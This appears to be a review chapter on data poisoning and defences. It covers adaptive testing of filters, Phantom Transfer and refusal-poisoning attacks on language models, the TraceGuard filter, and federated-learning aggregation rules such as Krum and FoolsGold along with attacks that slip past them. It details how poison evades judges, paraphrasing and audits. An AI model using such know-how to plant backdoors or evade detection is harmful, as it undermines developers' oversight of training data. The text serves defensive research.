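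*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence has been completely specified, with full knowledge of it. If the defenders then change the defence, it has to be tested again with an attack designed for the new version. The paper compares this to evaluating a model on held-out test data, which loses its value once developers adjust the model to it.

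Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. They blamed this largely on the difficulty of testing security and gave advice on how to do it properly.

Even researchers who tried to follow such advice often tested too weakly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had all attempted adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated because each attack needs careful adjustment to the defence. A developer who runs a standard "adaptive attack" program may therefore still be running a static test.

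Researchers in some related fields were late to adopt adaptive testing, which uses attacks designed for the specific defence. A graph neural network makes predictions from the connections between items, such as citations between papers, and an attacker can mislead it by adding or removing connections. Mujkanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that almost none of the papers proposing defences for these networks included adaptive tests. They designed attacks against seven defences, and some of these attacks changed the graph before training while others changed it afterwards. All seven defences were less robust than their developers had reported, and some did worse than an ordinary network with no defence.

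This comparison with an undefended network is useful because a weak test can exaggerate a defence's benefits, and may even make a defence that leaves the model more vulnerable look like a modest improvement. Mujkanovic and colleagues also saved the altered graphs from their attacks as a first check for future defences. A defence that fails on these graphs isn't robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

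Research on language models has produced similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues reported that most of the recent defences they examined failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

### What an adaptive test of a source filter needs

Work on web data already includes several parts of such a test. Graf and colleagues let their simulated attacker adapt the wording of comments but not the choice of host page, and the choice of page seems to matter much more. The calculation in which 6,300 attempts fell to 350 covers that choice, but it only estimates what would happen if someone tried.

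In a full test, the developer would give a separate group of testers a complete description of the filter, including the lists, the rules for adding and removing sources, any score limits and the rest of the curation pipeline. The testers would also get a realistic budget, such as $1,000, fifty accounts and three months. If the developer adjusts the filter after seeing the results, the old results no longer count and the testers need another attempt.

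The rules should let testers change existing material as well as add new material. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker only add data, reasoning that changing existing data would require breaking into the system first. That assumption is sensible for a company collecting product reviews, but anyone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the content at an address the filter already allows. An allowlist would get a perfect score on a test that only let attackers register new sites, even though it would not stop this attack.

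Testers should try every way into the admitted sources that an attacker could afford, and count a false claim as planted if any of them works. Suppose they try to plant ten false claims, and buying domains works for five while posting in comment sections works for the other five. Each method has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can afford both plants all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting this way for images, using the most successful attack on each image.

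If any part of the filter learns from the crawl, testers have to recompute that part with the poison included. Reusing reputation scores computed once from clean data would be easier, but it would turn the filter into an oracle defence, whose scores the poison can't affect. In the results for handwritten digits, error was 4% with an oracle defence and 40% with one that learned from the poisoned data, which suggests how misleading such a test could be.

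The percentage of poison removed is a poor measure of success. A filter that removes 99% of 100,000 poisoned documents leaves 1,000, which is four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor. A better test is to train a model on the filtered corpus and measure its behaviour, including after post-training. Where this is too expensive, testers can count the poisoned documents that survive and compare that number with what is known about how many documents that type of poison needs. They should also measure how much honest data the filter removes, since a filter could pass the other tests by rejecting the entire web.

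When an attack fails, the testers need to know what stopped it. FineWeb's filters removed most nonsense pages that had no full stops but kept most that did, so a test using only pages without full stops would have made the filters look effective. A source filter could also look effective by accident if the quality classifier removed the pages that a blocklist had missed. Running the test with and without the source filter would show how much that filter contributes.

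Testers can simulate most attacks on archived pages or private copies of a dataset, so none of this requires planting poison on live sites. But they can't tell from an archived page whether a moderator would have deleted a comment.

### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the danger?

Real attackers usually know less than the attackers in these experiments. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker can see the clean training data, the training method and the test data. Someone posting comments on the motoring blog sees none of these when the developer keeps its corpus private. Carlini and Jagielski's team found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison the datasets they examined. If most poisoning on the web is careless, a blocklist that stops careless poisoning may prevent most of the harm that would otherwise occur, which a worst-case test wouldn't show.

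Koh and colleagues accept that a real attacker may lack some of this information, but they argue that a system should be safe even against someone who has it. They also tested how much the information matters and found that their attacks remained strong when the attacker didn't know the test data. For web text, even an attacker who knows only the language of the corpus can save a good deal of work.

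The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the team checked only a small sample of LAION-400M's changed domains and backdoors are hard to notice. Attackers may change their methods once a filter starts to hinder them, as email spammers did when blocklists began to work.

If a fully informed attacker seems unrealistic, the developer can limit the testers more tightly, for example by giving them no access to the clean data, no feedback from the pipeline and little money. The testers should still look for the best attack within those limits, because reusing an old attack would also assume that the attacker never thinks of anything new. Where both kinds of result are available, it makes sense to publish both. For the car adverts, that would mean reporting no harm from the £30,000 fakes and up to £182 from a seller who knows the limit.

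## Can the content give poison away when the source does not?

A source filter lets through poison that comes from a trusted site or supplier, so the developer can only examine the data itself. This sometimes works very well, but it depends on whether the poison has to contain something unusual to have its effect. In some recent experiments, it apparently didn't.

### Poison that looks like junk

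In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used poisoning defensively, to help a dataset's owner tell whether somebody had trained a language model on it. Their poison teaches a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although that exchange never appears in the training data. The poison is text that they calculated would change a model's parameters in much the same way as training on the exchange itself.

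The method worked when less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. For a model that had never seen the data, this would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tokens. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the poisoned data, it happened so often that the probability of a coincidence was below 1 in 10^55.

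A developer who searched the data for the secret would find nothing. But the poison was a jumble of half-connected words, and a quality classifier published by NVIDIA rated every piece of it as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues concluded that a developer could easily filter it out.

This is a good result for content filtering, but the attack was static. The team hadn't tried to make the poison inconspicuous, and they warned that further work could do so. They also didn't report how much clean text the classifier would have rejected, and quality classifiers for web text often reject a lot of it.

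### Harmless answers that change a model's preferences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison that was meant to be hard to notice. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a model on a set of requests and answers to make its replies shorter. This does shorten the replies, but it also makes the model favour a person, country or religion that the answers never mention.

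The experiments build on subliminal learning, an effect other researchers reported in 2025. In one example, a model came to like owls after training on strings of numbers written by another model that liked owls. The effect largely failed to pass between different kinds of model, which made it an unlikely route for a real attack. Draganov and colleagues produced a similar effect between different kinds of model, using ordinary text.

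The researchers had a "teacher" model with an assigned preference write brief answers to requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 examples. They then removed any answer in which a keyword search or a second language model found a trace of that preference. Among the answers left in the pro-United Kingdom dataset, one converts 15°C to 59°F and another defines an API as "a software intermediary".

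The team fine-tuned four "student" models on these datasets and asked each one roughly fifty versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table shows how often each student named the target when the teacher was Gemma 3, Google's open model with 12 billion parameters. Students trained on clean answers from the same teacher named the target at most 2% of the time.

| Student model | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
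|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |

The table's average is 51%. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the average was 37%, and its pro-Stalin data had almost no effect on any student. Draganov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have refused to play a Stalin admirer.

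An attacker can't easily predict which targets will work. In a separate experiment with 30 public figures, the largest Gemma 3 model named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often after poisoning and Marie Curie 46 points more often, but the rates for Pablo Picasso and Al Capone didn't change. The effect tended to be stronger for people the model already favored, though this pattern was weak in the largest model.

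### A judge that knows how the attack works

Draganov and colleagues count eleven defences, though one, removing a random 10% of the examples, is only a baseline. Two looked for words that were unusually common in the suspect data. Two used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to pick out suspicious examples, and another had the same model paraphrase every answer. Four converted the examples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looked for unusual examples or groups of examples. The last was a classifier trained on labelled poison.

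The hardest test for the attack was a version of the judge that received a full explanation, including the target, how the team had made the data and what kinds of hints to look for. A real developer would never know this much, but the judge still removed only 1.4% of the pro-Catholicism examples and 5.8% of the pro-United Kingdom ones, with the other two datasets in between. One removed answer used a British expression that does not promote the country, listing "Bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party.

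The judge did much better on other attacks, where individual examples contained something it could recognise. A version with no inside knowledge removed every example containing a known trigger word. The informed version removed every example in a set of facts about Hitler that leads a model to adopt his persona. In a more subtle attack, the name of a flower stood for the answer to a hidden multiple-choice question. A stronger model, GPT-5, removed all 1,035 coded examples and none of 1,035 ordinary ones once it had the code.

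The judge's poor result on Phantom Transfer doesn't show that a different or stronger judge would do equally badly. Before the test, the team had used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with a similar explanation of the attack, to remove every hint it could find from the poisoned data. The test is still fair, because an adaptive attacker would do the same if the developer's filter were a commercial model that anyone can use.

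The classifier's results suggest that the poisoned data still contained detectable traces. Draganov and colleagues trained it on thousands of labelled examples from clean data and the four poisoned datasets, then tested it on new examples. It identified which of the five sources an example came from about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after the main defences were applied.

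| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Remove a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge with a full explanation | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each percentage comes from one training run and about fifty questions, so a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance. The classifier stopped the pro-Stalin attack, whose poison it detected best. It weakened the other three attacks without stopping them, and that may have come partly from training on far fewer examples, since only 4,266 remained in the pro-United Kingdom dataset. After filtering with the four methods that looked for unusual examples or groups, the model still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time.

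Paraphrasing was the most effective of the defences the team tried on all four students. After paraphrasing, the students named the target 36% of the time on average, compared with 48% after the informed judge and 56% after random removal. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing had destroyed nearly all the gibberish poison but only about a third of plain claims. Phantom Transfer may survive for a similar reason, because a paraphrase changes an answer's words but mostly keeps what it mentions. When GPT-5.1-mini rewrote the party list, it changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags" but kept the same three items in the same order.

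Draganov and colleagues think different language models may learn many of the same associations between subjects and ways of writing, so that a slight change in wording and framing influences them all in the same way. This would explain why the effect passes between models, and why answers to open-ended requests carried it better than answers to requests with only a few reasonable replies. They haven't identified which features of the text are responsible, so developers don't yet know what to remove.

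### Why limits on each source help here

Phantom Transfer has only been tested in fine-tuning, and nearly all the datasets were completely poisoned. A developer who buys or downloads a whole dataset from one supplier could receive one like that, but this is very different from an attacker planting a few comments in a web corpus.

To see how much clean data would weaken the attack, Draganov and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The poison rate mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for gibberish backdoors, where 250 documents were enough at every size they tried. The evidence for the importance of the poison rate is fairly thin, since it comes from one student model, one target and two dataset sizes.

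If the result holds more generally, capping each source would be much more useful against this kind of poison than against simple backdoors. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 examples and takes at most 1,000 from any contributor. An attacker who needs 250 examples can supply them all from one account, while an attacker who needs 40% of the data has to supply 40,000 examples from at least 40 accounts. If the developer expands the dataset to a million examples and keeps the same cap, the first attacker still needs one account, but the second needs 400.

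The 40% figure is only an illustration, because the experiments didn't establish a minimum. The cap would also fail if one person could easily open 400 accounts. Using a different language model for each account might not weaken the attack much. When Draganov and colleagues combined poisoned answers from Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 in equal parts, GPT-4.1 mini still named the United Kingdom and Catholicism 44% of the time and Reagan 22%.

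A developer could also dilute the poison with clean data, but that requires a lot of data the developer already has reason to trust. Checking the content doesn't provide that reason when poisoned and clean examples look alike.

### Refusals that look like safety training

Poisoned examples can also escape detection by resembling data the developer wants. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning data normally includes polite refusals. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) added refusals of harmless requests about a chosen group or subject, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. With 2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the open 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 refused 68% of requests about the targets. Models poisoned at a higher rate refused only about 2% of other harmless requests.

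This kind of poison can lead to discrimination in applications built on the model. When the team took a model with a poison rate of 1% and fine-tuned it to give medical advice, it refused 23% of questions from patients who described themselves as South Asian. It rarely refused the same questions from other patients.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested a filter that removes examples with high loss, meaning those the model predicts badly during training. Earlier researchers had proposed this because they expected a model to learn its ordinary task faster than the poison. In a set of 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned, removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison, slightly less than the 50% expected from removing half the data at random.

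The filter removed 5,000 examples, including 48 of the 100 poisoned ones. The other 52 remained in a dataset half the size, so the poison rate rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. The team thinks the model had already learned to refuse during its safety training, so the new refusals weren't especially hard for it to predict. Koh and colleagues had evaded a loss filter by designing poison that fitted the model well, but here the developer's own safety training may have had the same effect.

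The filter was a secondary subject of the study. Al Mamun and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker trains on poisoned data privately and then publishes the resulting adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. A developer who downloads the adapter never sees the training data, so a content filter can't help.

### Comparing examples across a dataset

A single refusal may look reasonable even when hundreds of refusals about the same group do not, so comparing examples with each other may reveal more than judging them one at a time. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a content filter on this principle in *TraceGuard*, for datasets of images with accompanying text. They argue that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another, and that this should leave a pattern across the dataset.

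For instance, an attacker who wants a model to give many different pictures the same description has to repeat that description, so those examples will have similar text but different images. TraceGuard calculates six measures to detect such patterns. Some compare an example's nearest neighbours among the images with its nearest neighbours among the texts. Others detect repeated phrases and test whether deleting one makes the text fit the surrounding images better. The filter ranks all examples by these measures, combines the results into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. It then decides how many to remove without knowing the poison rate.

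Li and colleagues tested this filter on 19 attack set-ups. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples, while the next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. In models trained on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups and at most 10% of the time in 17.

A high removal rate didn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up experiment, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison cut it to 1.6%, so the few poisoned examples TraceGuard missed were evidently enough for the attack to work.

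Unlike many proposals for filters, *TraceGuard* includes attacks designed against the filter itself. The attackers in these tests knew how it worked and could alter the images, vary the wording of the poison, or do both. The outcome depended on the attack:

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Poison removed | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Nav | Wording | 100% | 0.67% |
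| BadCLIP++ | Wording | 100% | 4.2% to 9.0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Wording, two versions | 12.67% | 16.49%, up from 1.55% |

When the attacker changed both the images and the wording of BadCLIP++, the filter found only 1% of the poison. But even with no filter in place, these changes reduced the attack's success rate from 87.4% to 8.1%, which supports the idea that hiding the pattern weakens the attack. The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because two wordings were enough to hide most of its poison and the attack still worked about one time in six.

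Li and colleagues report other weaknesses that would matter on the web. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four poisoning rates they tested below 5%, and even 1% would be enormous for a web corpus. It also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of a clean dataset that combined several sources. The last figure is discouraging because a web corpus combines millions of sources. The filter's results also depended on which model compared the images and text, and it recovered only part of the poison when a dataset contained several attacks at once.

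TraceGuard can't be applied to a text-only corpus as it stands, because most of its measures compare text with images. A similar filter might work for refusals by comparing the answers to matching questions about different groups. Phantom Transfer would probably be harder to filter, because its examples share no known phrase or association, and the four methods that looked for unusual groups didn't stop it.

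### Auditing the model and tracing the data

Content checks are most useful against poison that needs junk text, a recognisable trigger or a repeated target. They also restrict attackers who know about them, as the weakened version of BadCLIP++ shows. They do much less against examples that are individually normal and differ from clean data only by a slight bias in wording. Against such examples, a developer can test the trained model or find out more about how the data was produced.

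Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models that favoured Reagan. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third scores the conversation, gave the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, but gave a clean model 6.4. Asking the models directly about their favourite things and their loyalties worked better. A judge found something wrong with the poisoned models in every evaluation, compared with 30% for the clean one. It was worse at identifying the problem, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model. The only clean model in this comparison was Gemma 3, so the results for the other three models are harder to interpret.

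The team also made a backdoored version that favours Catholicism only when a prompt mentions Reagan. The informed judge and paraphrasing failed to remove this backdoor from the data. Direct questioning raised suspicion about the backdoored models between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the model, and never identified the backdoor. The auditors would have had to mention Reagan to see the behaviour, and they had no clue that he was the trigger.

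Ordinary capability tests may provide another warning. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on clean answers from Gemma 3, but between 23% and 36% after training on poisoned ones. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. A developer might notice such a drop without suspecting poison, since training a model to give very short answers could also lower its score.

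Detecting poison by looking inside a model has so far depended on knowing what to look for. Al Mamun and colleagues tested a method that detects poisoned behaviour from activity patterns in the model's artificial neurons. It was at least 98% accurate on older attacks but only 5% to 13% accurate on their own refusal attack. They had trained the detector on refusals about men and tested it on refusals about the Democratic Party, and it apparently couldn't generalise. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which might not require knowing the target in advance.

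They also recommend combining audits of the model with checks on the dataset as a whole and its provenance. For a fine-tuning dataset like the ones in *Phantom Transfer*, a useful provenance record would list which model wrote the answers and what instructions it had. The answers don't reveal this, and a dishonest supplier could falsify the record. A developer who generates the answers in-house knows both the model and the instructions.

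## What happened when shared training filtered its participants?

In federated learning, many participants train one model together while keeping their data to themselves. A server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it on local data and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates, applies the result and starts the next round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) names Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri among the products that use this method.

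Each participant is a source, and the server can accept, limit or reject the model updates it sends. The server never receives the training data, so it has to filter based on the updates. Researchers have tested many of these filters against attackers who adapt to them, but they have rarely run such tests on filters for web data.

### How Krum and the trimmed mean choose updates

The simplest way to combine updates is to average them, but a single attacker can then control the result. Suppose five participants each propose how much to raise one parameter. The four honest ones propose 10, 13, 15 and 20, which average 14.5. An attacker who knows these numbers can bring the average of all five to −20 by sending −158.

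Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one attacker can do this to any fixed weighted average that includes every participant. Their alternative, a rule called Krum, assumes that at most f of the n participants are hostile and that n is greater than 2f + 2. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates. It then applies the update with the lowest total and discards the others.

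With five participants and one attacker, each score covers the two nearest updates:

| Participant | Proposed change | Krum score if the attacker sends −158 | Krum score if the attacker sends 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 10 | 34 | 10 |
| Honest B | 13 | **13** | 8 |
| Honest C | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Honest D | 20 | 74 | 74 |
| Attacker | −158 or 11 | 57,465 | **5** |

Krum keeps the honest update of 13 when the attacker sends −158. But if the attacker sends 11, that update has the lowest score, so Krum keeps it instead. The parameter then rises by 11 rather than 13. The error is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round.

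Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One could send an extreme update that pulls the group's centre towards it, and the other could send an update at the new centre, which would then look the most typical.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the trimmed mean, which treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the proposed values, drops the f highest and f lowest, and averages the rest. When the attacker sends −158, the server drops −158 and 20 and averages the other three values to get 12.7. This is still below the honest average of 14.5 because the rule discarded the highest honest number along with the attacker's and kept the lowest honest one. No other number from the attacker could bring the result below 12.7.

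*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a similar example for the median, or middle value. Three honest participants propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers propose −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which came from an honest participant but moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Krum and the trimmed mean work best when malicious updates are far from honest ones, but an attacker can keep malicious updates close to honest ones. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes an experiment with ten participants in which Krum selected the malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

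*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) examines how much harm an attacker can do without standing out. Honest updates differ because each participant trains on different examples. In the paper's attack, the hostile participants first train normally, which lets the attacker estimate the average and spread of each parameter. They then all send the same update, with every parameter shifted slightly from its average. Some honest values are further from the average than the malicious ones, so a filter can't remove the malicious values based on distance alone.

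The experiments used 51 participants and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, a fifth of the participants tried to make the model less accurate. In another, 24% tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a chosen class. Bulyan, in the table, is a rule that combines Krum with trimming.

| Server's rule | Fall in accuracy | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images with the backdoor |
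|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The model's accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%, so the falls in the second column must be relative to that figure.

Plain averaging did best because the honest participants diluted the small shifts. But a server can't rely on it, since one participant sending an extreme update would ruin the model. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could have one hostile participant send such an update and use the others for the subtle attack. A stronger version of their backdoor also worked every time against plain averaging in a test on handwritten digits.

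Krum did worst because it applies a single participant's whole update. This model had about a million parameters, and even a typical honest update is far from the average in some of them, so an update that is slightly wrong in every parameter can be closer to the others overall than an honest one. With 5% of participants hostile, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

### Attackers who know only part of the system

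The hostile participants in these experiments didn't see anyone else's data. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) measured how much less effective an attack is without that information. In most of their experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 participants and tried to push the model in the opposite direction to the one it would otherwise take.

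They designed separate attacks for Krum and the trimmed mean, and also used the trimmed-mean attack against the median. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the most harmful update that Krum would still select, and the other hostile participants send nearly identical updates to lower that update's score. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values at or just beyond the highest or lowest honest values, much as in the example with five participants.

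An attacker with full knowledge saw every participant's update. One with partial knowledge saw only the updates from the 20 hostile participants and used them to estimate the rest. For comparison, the team tried a static attack in which hostile participants trained on wrongly labelled data. The table shows the share of test images that the final model got wrong.

| Data and rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
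|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Digits, median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Clothing, Krum | 16% | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| Clothing, trimmed mean | 10% | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| Clothing, median | 9% | 12% | 21% | 29% |

A developer who tested the three rules only against wrong labels would have thought they were all safe. Hiding the honest updates from the attacker helped much more in some cases than in others. For the digits with the trimmed mean, a partially informed attacker did just over a quarter as much damage as a fully informed one, but for the clothing images with Krum, it did almost as much.

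Hiding the rule protected the server more, as long as the attacker guessed the wrong one. On the digits, a server using Krum had an error of 14%. An attack designed for Krum raised it to 70%, while an attack designed for the trimmed mean left it unchanged. A server using the trimmed mean had an error of 12%, which rose to 25% under the attack designed for the trimmed mean but only to 15% under the attack designed for Krum.

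Keeping a filter secret can therefore help, but these results give little reason to depend on it. The attack by Baruch and colleagues worked against several rules, even though the attacker didn't know which one the server used. Fang and colleagues note that a provider may publish its rule to gain participants' trust. For web data, an attacker who can't see a private corpus can still use millions of ordinary pages the way the 20 hostile participants used their own updates.

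Fang and colleagues also tried removing the updates that most worsened the model's performance on 100 trusted test images. When they measured performance by the model's loss, this completely stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean on a server using that rule. On a server using Krum, the attack designed for Krum still caused 58% error. The trimmed-mean attack didn't account for the check, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

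### Participants who act too much alike

Krum and the trimmed mean work only if the number of attackers stays below a limit, but Sybils, the false participants that one party creates, can exceed any limit if accounts are free. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) demonstrated this with ten honest participants who each held examples of one digit. Two Sybils joined with pictures of 1s labelled as 7s, and because they outnumbered the only participant with correctly labelled 1s, the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

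The FoolsGold defence assumes that Sybils pursue the same goal and therefore send similar updates. The server adds up each participant's past updates and measures the angles between the totals. If two totals point in nearly the same direction, it gives both participants less weight. FoolsGold keeps a record of each participant, so it is closer to a reputation score than Krum is. It also needs no limit on the number of attackers. In one test, it stopped 990 Sybils from overwhelming ten honest participants.

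Similarity between updates counts as a sign of honesty in Krum but of collusion in FoolsGold. When honest participants hold very different data, their updates can differ more than the Sybils' do. Fung and colleagues found that in this case Multi-Krum, which averages several updates instead of keeping one, removed the honest participants. FoolsGold could instead misclassify honest participants with similar data as Sybils, but it kept the attack's success rate below 1% in tests with varying amounts of shared data.

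The Sybils in those tests had not tried to disguise their updates, so Fung and colleagues also tested some that did. In one attack, two Sybils added opposite random noise to their updates. The noise made the updates look different but cancelled out when the server combined them. The attack worked when FoolsGold compared all the parameters but failed when it compared only the most important tenth or fewer, because most of the noise was in parameters that didn't matter. But comparing too few parameters made honest participants look like colluders and reduced the model's accuracy.

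A second attack was harder to stop. The Sybils calculated how similar they looked and sent poison only when the similarity was low. At a very cautious setting, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest participant who held correct examples of the targeted digit. Without FoolsGold, slightly more than one would have been enough. Fung and colleagues concede that a knowledgeable attacker with enough Sybils can defeat their defence. FoolsGold therefore multiplies the number of accounts the attacker needs by perhaps ten, which matters only if accounts take money or effort to create.

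FoolsGold also does poorly against a lone attacker, who has no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time by combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum. FoolsGold also compares every pair of participants, or about 12.5 million pairs when there are 5,000 participants. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies the computation this requires as an obstacle to using FoolsGold in large systems.

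### How many participants can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most of this research gives the attacker far too much power. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its participants would mean controlling 250 million phones. They think an attacker who breaks into devices and rewrites their updates could realistically compromise at most 0.01% of participants, or 0.1% if the attacker only feeds false data to the devices.

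Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's price of about $25 each. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software working, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

The two sides differ mainly in these assumptions:

| Assumption | Baruch and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
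|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 51 to 100 | 1,000 to 34,000 in experiments, up to billions in practice |
| Share that is hostile | Usually 20% to 24% | At most 0.01% or 0.1% in realistic conditions |
| Participants in each round | Usually all | 25 to 50 in experiments |
| Fake participants | Fang and colleagues allow them | The provider keeps them out |
| Attacker's goal | More errors, and backdoors in Baruch and colleagues' work | More errors |

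Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, attacks reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point on three datasets when the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding. Norm-bounding simply shrinks any update above a set size. The team had designed new, adaptive attacks for each rule. Their results strongly support norm-bounding, which needs much less computation than Krum and, unlike Krum, discards no honest participant's update. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, accuracy was 86.6% with norm-bounding but only 46.9% with Krum.

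They also found that limiting how much data each participant contributes was a very effective defence against false data. This is the same idea as capping the amount taken from each source in a web corpus.

The evidence that plain averaging is safe is weaker. When an attack rewrites updates on 0.01% of devices, the loss on handwritten characters is ten percentage points according to the paper's introduction, but about two according to its results section. Plain averaging is protected largely by the small number of participants chosen in each round. If the server picks 50 at random and 0.01% are hostile, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But according to the paper, real systems may pick up to 5,000, in which case about 39% of rounds would include one.

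Shejwalkar and colleagues took their realistic percentages from surveys of deployed systems and discussions with experts. Their case also depends on keeping Sybils out, and they argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its account checks before using federated learning. That is reasonable advice for a phone company, but it doesn't solve the problem that FoolsGold addresses. They also didn't test backdoors, which can work without lowering a model's overall accuracy.

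*XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which hostile participants don't collude, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) analyses the Multi-Krum defence. Experiments like these can show what happens when a given share of participants is hostile, but not how large that share is in a deployed system.

### From participants to web pages

A server that uses Krum or FoolsGold sees every update and knows which account sent it. Some systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined result, so these filters can't work. Corpus builders usually have a similar problem because they see a page's address but rarely know who wrote the page, as with the comments on the motoring blog.

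A server can also bound the norm of each participant's update, which directly limits how far one participant can move the model in a round. A cap on the number of documents from a domain limits only the amount of text, and a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. So the finding that 0.01% of participants can do little harm to accuracy doesn't mean that an attacker who controls 0.01% of web pages is harmless.

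The attacks that hide among honest updates are more relevant to the web. They work because honest participants differ from one another, and websites differ far more than phones running the same keyboard. A filter that removes unusual sites would have to set very loose limits or lose a lot of honest material. A filter that removes sites for being too similar, as FoolsGold does with participants, could remove honest newspapers that print the same news agency story and miss an attacker who uses a language model to reword one claim for a hundred sites.

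The closest match to federated learning is probably a fine-tuning dataset that a developer collects from registered contributors. The developer knows which account supplied each example, can read the examples, and can compare accounts before training. A FoolsGold-style comparison might expose accounts that push the model in the same direction, but its value would still depend on how hard it is for one person to open many accounts.

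## What can be guaranteed when some sources are hostile?

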